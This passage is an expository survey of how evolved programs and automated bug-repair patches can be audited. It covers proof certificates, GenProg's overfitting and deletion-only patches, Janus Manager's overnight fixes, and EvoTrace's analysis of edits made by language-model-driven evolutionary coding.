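Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, tested whether the timing of the checks matters. Their searches choose numerical settings for spacecraft controllers rather than writing code. In one task, a craft that starts just over a metre from its target must dock under a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. Each candidate comes with a certificate, much like Verdier and Mazo's V, that a program checks using exact fractions.

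Researchers ran a search by random mutation 20 times, ranking controller designs by their performance in simulation. None of the 10,120 new designs had a valid certificate. When they repeated the search but reserved half of the surviving places for certified designs, 515 of 10,120 had one. They also tried to find new certificates for 9,399 designs from the first search that had passed a basic stability test, and succeeded with two. The other designs may still be safe, since failing to find a proof does not show that a controller is dangerous. But an auditor who waits until a search is over may find no designs that can be proved safe.

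Language models make it possible to evolve ordinary code under the same rule. In *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes C programs together with formal statements of what each function requires and guarantees. A program scores one point if the verification tool Frama-C accepts its form and another if Frama-C proves that the code matches the statements. On 68 tasks, 90.36% of the programs from the best configuration passed verification, compared with 85.36% for the best earlier method. When given only a short description of each function's purpose, the two methods reached 88.33% and 65%.

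These percentages measure agreement between the code and a specification that the model also wrote. If the specification for sorting a list requires only that the result be in ascending order, a function that overwrites every element with zero meets it. The score doesn't measure how much a specification requires, and weak specifications are easier to prove, so selection may favour them. An auditor has to read the specification, which is usually easier to read than the code.

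### Checking each answer instead

Sometimes it is enough to limit a program's output. Verdier and Mazo pass each controller's output through `max(low, min(high, output))`, which keeps the command to the motor between the two limits whatever the evolved expression computes. This bound takes one line to prove and does not depend on the size of the program, but a command within the limits can still be wrong.

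A stronger guard checks whether each answer is correct. *SEVerA* (2026) pairs a generative model with a contract and a fallback program that always satisfies the contract. In one example, the model adds notes to a program to help a proof tool. The system rejects any suggestion that would alter the program itself, and if it rejects them all, it returns the original program. The guarantee holds whatever the model's parameters are, so further training can't break it.

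*Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) uses a similar check during evolution. Its system, CHECKMATE, runs each evolved program on training problems and uses a solver to check the answers against a formal specification. This does not prove that the program will be right on other problems. But a user could also run the checker on every answer the finished program gives and reject the wrong ones, which would sometimes leave the user without an answer. This suits tasks such as scheduling, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It is less useful when there is no fallback or an answer is needed at once.

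### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Many of Katz and Peled's runs first produced programs that ensured mutual exclusion between two processes and avoided deadlock, but could leave one process waiting forever. The search continued because the specification also required that neither process starve. Without that requirement, these programs would have met the specification. Jain and colleagues check their final proofs with a small, trusted program, and they note that it "cannot check intent".

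A proof also relies on a model of the machine. The proof of the evolved four-line algorithm assumes that each process can read the other's changes immediately. On an ordinary PC, a new value can wait briefly in a buffer before other processors can read it. Both processes could then raise their flags, read each other's flags as 0 and use the resource at the same time. Programmers prevent this with an extra instruction that empties the buffer, but the model has no buffer, so the checker could not detect that the instruction was needed.

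Jain and colleagues' proofs use a model in which a thruster changes the craft's speed during each one-second step but affects its position only from the next step on. When they used a more exact model for one task, pursuing a moving target, the ranking of the best controllers changed. They also rechecked 12 docking designs with a limit on thrust and could certify 11. When they allowed for small measurement and rounding errors in 24 docking and pursuit designs, all 24 kept their certificates. They could make these checks because they knew what to add to the model. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on cells with no connected path to its output, so a proof based on the wiring diagram would have missed the effect of those cells.

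## Records of evolved changes to working software

Few working programs have a formal specification, but many have tests, which an evolutionary search can use to score variants of the program. When the search starts from a program that people wrote and makes small edits to it, researchers call the method genetic improvement. A reviewer can compare each edit with the original code and can often ask the programmers who wrote that code.

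### How GenProg evolves a patch

GenProg repairs bugs in C programs. The user supplies the faulty program, a test that fails because of the bug and several tests that pass. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg*, describe the search as follows:

1. GenProg records which statements each test runs. It changes only statements that the failing test runs, and mostly avoids those that a passing test runs too.
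2. It creates 40 variants of the program through random edits. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps two statements. GenProg never writes new statements. It assumes that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it correctly in another.
3. It runs every variant on the tests. A variant earns 1 point for each test that the original program passed and 10 for each test that the original failed.
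4. It selects the better scorers, recombines and mutates them, and repeats this for up to ten generations or until a variant passes every test.

One of the bugs let an attacker crash or take over a small web server, nullhttpd, by sending a request with a negative length. The original program passes six tests and fails the attack test, which gives it a score of 6, while a full repair scores 16. A variant that survives the attack but fails the other six scores 10, so it is more likely than the original to become a parent. A partial repair that still fails the attack test gets no extra points. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* notes that bugs with a single failing test are common, so evolution often has little to guide it. GenProg's repair sent such requests to another function in the server that already checked the length, while the developers added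 the missing check.

The first variant to pass every test typically contains at least ten times as many changes as the repair needs, which makes it hard to inspect. GenProg therefore discards changes that don't affect the test results, until removing any one of the rest would make a test fail. On 16 programs, the final patches averaged 5.1 lines. This simplification is checked only against the tests, but discarding a change restores code that a person wrote, whereas simplifying a program evolved from scratch does not.

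According to *ARJA* (2017), later versions of GenProg store each candidate as a list of edits, such as "replace statement 7 with statement 13", rather than as a whole program.

### Five correct patches out of 414

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs taken from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. The average successful repair cost $7.32 in computing time, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

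Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the patches, applied them and ran the tests again:

| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as passing every test | 414 | 55 |
| Actually passed every test | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The other 304 patches were accepted because of errors in the testing. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not whether the image was right. For PHP, GenProg ran a PHP test script on the patched version of PHP, so a patch that crashed PHP also crashed the script, and GenProg could then count the test as passed. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches really passed.

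The 105 patches that passed every test but were wrong are a more serious problem, because better test scripts alone would not have caught them. Qi and colleagues found them by studying each patch in context, and wrote a new test to expose each one. They also found that 104 of the 110 patches that passed, however complicated they looked, only removed functionality. Each was equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to making a function or the program stop early.

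A patch can pass the tests by deleting a feature if the only test of that feature is the one that fails. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for numbers that are too large. In one test the check rejected something it should have accepted, but no test required it to reject anything, so the patches removed it. Removing the check reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to perform standard tasks such as decompressing files.

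Qi and colleagues built Kali to see how much the evolutionary search contributed. Kali only removes functionality, and it tries its options in a fixed order. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18. It found correct patches for three bugs, including the two that GenProg had fixed, so removing code is sometimes the right repair.

Qi and colleagues then repeated the GenProg runs that had produced wrong patches, using repaired scripts and the new tests. The runs produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those as well, GenProg produced no patches. One likely reason it found no correct patches is that its search space rarely contained one. Another repair system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg's contained only three of those patches.

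The count of 105 bugs is itself generous, since 36 of them were deliberate changes to what a program did.

### Passing one set of tests and failing another

A patch overfits if it passes the tests used to create it but fails others that check the same requirements. Smith, Barr and colleagues measured this in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also published in 2015, using homework from an introductory programming course. Each of the six assignments had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and the other generated automatically from a correct solution. The researchers used GenProg to repair programs with the instructor's tests, then ran the patched programs on the generated tests.

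GenProg found patches for 466 of 778 faulty programs. The median patch passed 75% of the generated tests. Minimising the patches did not change how well they did on these tests, so a short patch can still overfit. The students' own fixes also overfit, and did not do significantly better than GenProg's.

One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. This time GenProg used the six generated tests, and one of its patches removed part of an earlier condition and added this:

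```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one of the six tests, with input 2, 0, 1, has a second number smaller than the first. The third number happens to be the median, so the patched program passes. For 6, 2, 8 it returns 8, whereas the student's original program correctly returned 6. A run with a different random seed added `return n3` only where the original gave no answer, and that version is correct for every input. Both patched programs pass all six tests, but a reviewer would reject the first patch after asking why the third number should be the median whenever the second is smaller than the first.

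Smith and colleagues used programs of about 13 to 24 lines, so the 75% figure may not apply to large software. Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in tools that derive repairs by analysing what the code means, so the problem is not unique to evolution.

Both 2015 studies tested tools that are now more than a decade old, so their figures should not be read as failure rates for current tools. The problem they identified outlasted those tools. In June 2025, Qi and colleagues gave a talk at ISSTA, a software testing conference, to mark their paper's award as the conference's most influential.

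### Repairs found overnight

Janus Rehabilitation, a centre in Reykjavik, has used evolved repairs in software that its staff rely on every day. Janus Manager, a program of more than 25,000 lines of Python, helps over 40 employees plan and record clients' rehabilitation. Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing Bugs in Your Sleep*, describe how it repairs itself:

1. During the day, it records every input that causes an exception, an error that interrupts the program.
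2. After the last user logs off, it varies those inputs at random and turns the variants that cause the same exception into new tests.
3. It evolves lists of edits, 50 at a time, using mutation but no crossover. Half of each new generation consists of fresh random lists.
4. It stops when a list passes all the tests, or shortly before staff arrive in the morning. If it has found several fixes, it recommends the one with the fewest edits.
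5. The developers decide whether to use the fix, change it or discard it.

In six months the system found and fixed 22 bugs, trying between 353 and 478 lists of edits for each. Developers accepted 14 of the fixes unchanged. They removed edits that did nothing from four others and made small changes to the remaining four. In all, they deleted five of the 58 edits in the 22 suggestions. Haraldsson and colleagues estimate that the system roughly halved the cost of maintenance, because developers only had to check its suggestions.

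The new tests treat any answer as correct if the program raises no exception. Haraldsson and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer may be wrong, and rely on the developers to catch mistakes. For example, a function that finds free meeting times failed when the user left out the time of day. The repaired version uses 8:00 if it cannot read the time. Going by the printed code, it would do the same if someone typed 7.30 instead of 7:30. The user would get results for the wrong time, with no error message, and the nightly tests would pass.

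Another fix replaced a line that reads times such as 19:00 with one that requires seconds, as in 19:00:00. As printed, the new line would reject the times that the old one accepted. This was one of the four fixes that developers adjusted, but Haraldsson and colleagues do not record what the developers changed or why.

They report that nobody found any other bugs in released versions during those six months. This evidence is limited because the system detects only errors that raise exceptions. A wrong date in a client's plan would not appear in its log unless it also raised an exception. The published list also includes only bugs that the system fixed, so readers cannot calculate a rejection rate from it.

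### Facebook and Bloomberg

Large companies have also put automatic repairs in front of their engineers, but most of the published figures are for tools that do not use evolution:

| System | Does it use evolution? | What happened to its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Janus Manager | Yes, by mutation only | 14 accepted unchanged, 8 accepted after changes |
| SapFix (Facebook) | It searches for fixes, but search need not mean evolution | Some accepted and released, number not given |
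| B-Assist (Bloomberg) | No | 74.56% accepted in a study of 11 engineers |
| Refactoring tool (Bloomberg) | No | 5–8% accepted in daily work |

SapFix proposes fixes for crashes in Facebook's apps, and engineers have to approve each one. Facebook's announcement, *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, reported that human reviewers had accepted some of its patches and that these had reached users. The announcement's figure of about three quarters is the share of bug reports from Sapienz, a testing tool, that led developers to make a fix, not SapFix's acceptance rate. *Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020* (2020), a workshop report, lists SapFix and Janus Manager as examples of genetic improvement in use and calls for studies of the developers who work with such systems.

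Bloomberg's repair tool, Fixie, learns templates from its engineers' past fixes. B-Assist shows engineers patches from Fixie and other tools as suggestions on code they are already changing. In *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg*, Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues (2023) contrast B-Assist's acceptance rate with rates of 42–50% in earlier industrial studies and 5–8% for a refactoring tool that removes old feature switches. The refactoring tool sends engineers separate requests to review its changes. The researchers attribute its low rate largely to timing and relevance, since engineers tend to decline or overlook changes unrelated to their current work.

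An acceptance rate therefore partly measures whether engineers looked at the patches. They may ignore a patch without having found a fault in it, or accept one because they missed a fault. B-Assist's suggestions also include formatting corrections, which are easier to approve than changes to what a program computes. To learn how often review fails, a company would have to track accepted patches for months and count those it later withdrew or that caused harm. None of these acceptance figures includes such a follow-up.

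### What a reviewer needs besides a short patch

Experts can disagree about whether a patch is acceptable even when it is only a few lines long. Le Goues and colleagues inspected the patches for their 16 programs and considered them acceptable. One patch stopped a directory server from crashing by deleting the loop that read long codes. They argued that this was harmless because only about 30 codes were in use and the server could still handle 127. Another patch disabled PHP's replacement of single characters in text, which they thought was acceptable for blocking an attack but could be harmful in other settings. Qi and colleagues were stricter about GenProg's two original papers and judged the patches for 9 of the 11 bugs incorrect.

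These disagreements are about what a program should do, and its developers can usually settle them best because they know whether anyone uses the feature that a patch removes. Outsiders may not notice that the feature is gone, as when participants in Fry and colleagues' study correctly answered questions about a faulty GenProg fix.

Short patches are practical to review, and Qi and colleagues' results show that careful review can catch what tests miss. But a short patch can have large effects. Deleting a single check in libtiff left every program that used the library open to attack, so the reviewer has to understand the surrounding code as well as the edit. In these cases, human developers had written that code and could explain it.

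The developers at Janus could discard a fix they doubted and keep the program they had. A program evolved from scratch has no earlier version to return to, so an auditor who doubts one part may have to reject the whole program, because the other parts may depend on that part.

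## Search records of programs evolved with language models

The developers at Janus could compare each suggested fix with the program it changed. When a language model writes the changes, an auditor can often do this for a whole search, because the system starts from a complete program and can save every later version with its score. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is one such system. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its main loop:

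1. The user marks the parts of a program that may change and writes an evaluator that scores each version.
2. The system picks a parent from its store of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs and their scores, then replaces particular passages or rewrites the code entirely.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, and the system stores it with its score.

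Selection works much as it does in ordinary GP, but the model writes code as programmers do, with descriptive names, comments and familiar constructions.

These habits also limit which programs the model tries. In *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), a language model changed small programs for steering an agent around a grid, 300 times in a row, and the researchers kept every valid result. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared, so each of those chains contained at most about 20 different structures. Ordinary random mutation did not keep returning to earlier structures in this way. The model mostly varied details within a few templates, for example by swapping a left turn for a right turn. A reader will soon recognise the templates but still has to check the details, because they determine where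 the agent goes.

### The case for readable evolved code

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced FunSearch, which evolves single functions of up to 10 or 20 lines. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. The claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable was therefore about much shorter code than AlphaEvolve's, and Herrmann and Pallez still needed experiments to explain one FunSearch program.

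The best evidence that evolved programs can be readable comes from Google's data centres, where a system called Borg assigns jobs to machines. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an evolved rule had helped Borg do this for more than a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the rule uses machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, but still have others available. According to the article, the rule is especially valuable because engineers can easily interpret, debug and deploy the code. This is an advantage over a neural network, in which an engineer can rarely trace a bad decision to one line and correct it.

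A year in production is also a long test, but an average saving of 0.7% does not limit how the rule might behave under new conditions.

Novikov and colleagues also report a simplified circuit for Google's AI chips that they call "functionally equivalent" to the original. According to VentureBeat, the change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Equivalence is more useful to an auditor than readability, because if a solver proves that the two circuits agree on every input, nobody has to understand why the bits were unnecessary. The scheduling rule can't be checked against the old one in this way, because it was meant to make different decisions.

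Some of AlphaEvolve's programs, like the FunSearch programs that construct bad inputs for standard methods, only have to find something that people can check. One found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and anyone can confirm the method by algebra.

AlphaEvolve's use is spreading. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of the code for Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In July 2026, Google product manager Nawalgaria announced that AlphaEvolve was generally available to customers.

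Those customers have to say what counts as a good solution, which can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. An auditor should ask for these constraints, since they may not appear in the final program.

### What 121 searches changed

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* presents EvoTrace, a record of 121 searches with four open frameworks: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. Five language models wrote the changes. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles, and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Each search ran for 100 rounds, and together they produced 10,672 different programs. The researchers sorted the edits into nine types:

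| Edit type | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes only numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | Adjusts a routine but keeps its role |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component alongside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Gets the same result at lower cost |
| Bug fix | Corrects a defect |
| Pruning | Removes a part |
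| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside library |

A language model applied these labels. They exactly matched a researcher's labels on 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds that an edit raised the score were 1.55 times as high if it changed the architecture, 1.61 times as high if it improved efficiency and 3.58 times as high if it added or removed a library. The last figure is the least reliable because it rests on 104 edits and the automatic labelling did poorly on this type when the researcher checked it. In the paper's main example, the edit also replaced a three-line placeholder with a 127-line program, so much of the gain probably came from having a working program.

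About two-thirds of the edits had more than one label, so when the score rises after an edit, an auditor often can't tell which part of the edit was responsible. Even a single label can be misleading. One edit labeled "refactor" only moved a definition higher up in the file, yet the score rose by 9,248 points, probably because the earlier version did not compile.

The median path from the starting program to the best one was four edits long on the contest problems and six on the mathematical ones. An auditor can review that many edits one at a time, which would be impractical after thousands of generations of crossover. But the path omits other programs in the model's prompts, which the model may have copied from.

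On the mathematical tasks, the median program grew to 1.33 times its original number of lines and 1.70 times its original number of numeric constants, so an auditor has a little more code to read but many more values to account for. Contest programs barely changed in size, but they were long to begin with.

Scores also rose, so this growth is not necessarily bloat. The study's software, EvoReplay, can remove parts of a program and rerun it, but the paper does not report how many lines in the final programs are unnecessary.

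### Lines that come back

In the median search, about 30% of the lines added by edits were repeats of lines that earlier edits had deleted. The paper's main text describes these as exact repeats, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. Deleted lines typically returned after five rounds, and the share of repeats rose over time in 118 of the 121 searches.

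Repeatedly deleting and re-adding the same lines mainly wastes computing time and doesn't make the final program harder to read. But it affects how an auditor should interpret the search record, since a deleted line may have been good, and a line in the final program may be there only because the search stopped before deleting it again.

The researchers also tried to reproduce 36 edits that had set a new best score. For each edit, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs usually ran, but they were almost never identical to the original, and the median result was 76% of the original score. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the prompt and settings to reproduce the program. If someone runs the search again, the resulting program needs its own audit.

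Another experiment tested how much of the improvement came from constants alone. The researchers took 36 programs from partway through searches, had a language model choose up to eight constants in each, and used a standard tuning method to try 24 combinations of values. This improved 22 of the programs. The tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the full search in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one geometry problem, the full search reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886.

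An auditor who finds the final program too complicated could therefore ask for an earlier version with better constants. The study did not test whether those earlier versions are easier to understand.

### Gains that disappear on other tests

The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which the contest uses for judging. The researchers ran the private tests for 30 combinations of framework and problem. The result on the private tests improved from the starting program to the final one in nine cases, got worse in nine and stayed the same in twelve. Most of the declines were small, but three programs lost 489, 1,610 and 1,995 rating points.

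According to the paper's summary, two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but its counts for each framework (3 of 8, 1 of 7, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6) put three at or above that level. Either way, a better public score was no reason to expect a better private one. The problem itself didn't reliably predict the private result either. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

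Evolved programs can do well on new data. In *InferenceEvolve*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) evolved programs that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as the effect of job training on earnings. In their main analysis, they used 20% of the simulated datasets for the search and tested the final programs on the other 80%. On data from a 2022 competition, 8 of the 12 final programs had a lower error than the median human entry, and the best beat 51 of 58 entries. The test datasets came from the same benchmark as those used in the search, so the results are weaker evidence of how the programs would do on real studies.

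Real studies also lack a known right answer for scoring programs. When Wang and colleagues replaced the right answer with an estimate calculated from the observed data, the results varied by benchmark. On one of the four benchmarks, no evolved program beat the best standard method.

Performance on many datasets can still hide a fault. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Meta-SR*, had a language model evolve the rule that GP uses to choose parents when it fits equations to data. Their best rule, Omni, outperformed nine rules designed by experts in tests on 116 datasets. One part of it works like this:

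1. It takes 25 blocks of consecutive rows from the training data, with at least seven rows in each block.
2. For each block, it chooses the equation with the lowest error.
3. If equations tie, it chooses the simplest one.

Twenty-five blocks of seven rows require 175 rows. The smallest dataset used during evolution had 192 training rows, so every block was filled. With 70 rows, the last 15 blocks are empty. The code gives every equation an infinite error on an empty block, so they all tie, and the rule picks the simplest equation, however inaccurate.

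Zhang and colleagues found the bug by reading the code closely. Their repaired rule was more accurate on datasets with up to 100 training rows. It also produced larger equations, so anyone who judged the rules by equation size would have preferred the faulty one. The faulty line looks like careful programming because it handles empty blocks explicitly and prevents a crash.

### Code still grows without a limit

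Zhang and colleagues also tested whether code bloats when a language model writes it. To control bloat, their system asks for at most 30 lines in the prompt and considers both length and score when deciding which programs to keep. The full system's best programs had median lengths of 48 lines with GPT-4.1 Mini and 47 with GPT-5 Mini, which is over the requested limit but still short.

The clearest comparison comes from versions of the system that did not use its special method of pairing parents. The score is R², the share of the variation in the data that the resulting equations explain:

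| Model and prompt | Lines with bloat control | Lines without it | Score with | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with design advice | 43 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no advice | 41 | 222 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with design advice | 50 | 124 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no advice | 36 | 211 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Without bloat control, the code was about two to six times as long and scored no better, which is bloat in the original sense of the word. The figures are medians of only three runs, and the 222 comes from the one run that finished within 24 hours, but the pattern is the same in all four rows.

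Programs evolved with language models may grow long for a different reason than those in ordinary GP. Classical theories explain how selection can favour long programs when changes are random, while Zhang and colleagues point to the model's tendency to write long and intricate code. In either case, someone has to limit the length deliberately.

AlphaEvolve can use length and complexity to keep its stored programs diverse (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). A long program may then survive because it differs from the others, even if a shorter one scores just as well. However, Novikov and colleagues offer an option to have a language model grade programs for simplicity, and to include the grade in the score or reject programs that fail.

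The programs in *InferenceEvolve* also grew. The median length was 54 lines for baseline programs, 104 for evolved programs, and 119.5 for programs evolved without access to the right answers. Wang and colleagues also had language models describe each program in a paragraph for a scientific paper. The median description was 172.5 words for the baselines, and 263 and 279.5 words for the two evolved groups, respectively. Description length roughly measures how much there is to explain, so the extra code was probably not all padding. Error often fell too, but nobody tested which lines had helped by deleting them.

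Three language models classified 96 of the evolved programs. They agreed on the general family of method for 84 but on the closest published method for only 42. So an auditor may recognise the kind of program but be unable to rely on what statisticians have proved about a particular method. For example, many textbook methods estimate each person's chance of receiving the treatment from the data, but 15 of the programs used a constant or some other stand-in.

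### Names and comments that are wrong

Descriptive names and comments help a reader only if they are accurate, and evolution selects for the score, which does not depend on them. Zhang and colleagues print another evolved rule that outperformed the experts' designs. As it chooses the second parent, it adds a penalty for complicated equations and picks the candidate with the lowest total. With simpler names, the code is:

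```
penalty = (size + height) * (0.4 + 0.6*stage) / (40 + 60*stage)
divisor = 5 if stage < 0.5 else 10
total = correlation + penalty / divisor
```

In this code, `stage` rises from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at the end, but it has no effect on the penalty. The denominator, 40 + 60 × `stage`, is always 100 times the numerator, 0.4 + 0.6 × `stage`, so the fraction is always 0.01. This use of `stage` is a semantic intron written by a language model, although a comment describes the penalty as "adaptive".

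The formula's origin is easy to trace. The language model combined the penalty formulas of two parent programs. One parent's penalty rose during a run and the other's fell, so the changes cancel out in the combined formula.

The comment on the second line is "stronger complexity pressure late", but the pressure gets weaker later in the run. For an equation whose size and height add up to 50, the penalty is 0.5. The code divides this by 5 early in the run and by 10 later, so it adds 0.1 to the total early and 0.05 later. One of the parents has a similar mistake. Its comment describes the effect of complexity as softer early on, but the formula makes it 1.8 times as strong at the start as at the end.

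A variable name in the other parent is more seriously wrong. The program uses `mse_subset`, short for mean squared error on a subset of the data, to decide which equations are accurate. Going by the printed code, it subtracts each prediction from a stored value and squares the difference. That would be correct if the stored values were the right answers, but in this system they are already squared errors. Suppose the right answer is 5:

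| Prediction | Stored squared error | What the program calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 0 | (0 − 5)² = 25 |
| 3 (wrong) | 4 | (4 − 3)² = 1 |

The wrong prediction appears much better. The paper's comparison of the parents describes this quantity as the mean squared error, as its name suggests. The rule did well on one of the four training datasets, so its score gave little sign of a problem.

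AlphaEvolve's published code contains a smaller example. A line that sets the size of the random starting values has two comments above it, one about using a smaller scale and the other about increasing it slightly. The line multiplies the scale by 0.2. The same set of changes lowers the range of scales to try from 0.2–1.5 to 0.1–1.0, so the actual range after multiplication is 0.02–0.2. The comment about increasing the scale may be left over from an earlier version.

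These examples show that comments in successful evolved code can be false, but they don't show how often this happens. Researchers could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of programs from EvoTrace, which includes the full source of every program. They could also test whether programmers find more faults when the comments are removed.

### Constants without reasons

Some comments describe a change instead of the code. In an EvoTrace search for a good arrangement of points, an edit changed these settings, among others:

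| Setting | Old value and comment | New value and comment |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 250,000, "longer runs for better convergence" | 280,000, "more steps for deeper exploration" |
| Starting temperature | 0.15, "higher initial temperature for more exploration" | 0.12, "initial temperature" |
| Cooling rate | 0.99992, "slightly slower cooling" | 0.99993, "slightly slower cooling (compensate more steps)" |

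The program uses simulated annealing, a method that accepts many bad moves while its "temperature" is high and fewer as it cools. Someone who has only the final program can read in its comments that cooling is slightly slower, but can't tell what it is slower than. The comments give the direction of each change but no reason why a cooling factor of 0.99993 is better than 0.99992 or 0.9999.

The values also depend on one another. If the program multiplies the temperature by the cooling rate at every step, the old and new settings end at nearly the same temperature, about 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ respectively. Restoring only the old cooling rate would make the final temperature about 16 times lower. The last comment contains a hint of this connection, which is more help than a reader of ordinary GP code would get.

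The score rose by 0.067 after this edit, but the edit also changed the number of restarts and deleted the program's final phase, so the record doesn't show which change helped. To find out what a constant does, an auditor has to change only that constant and rerun the program.
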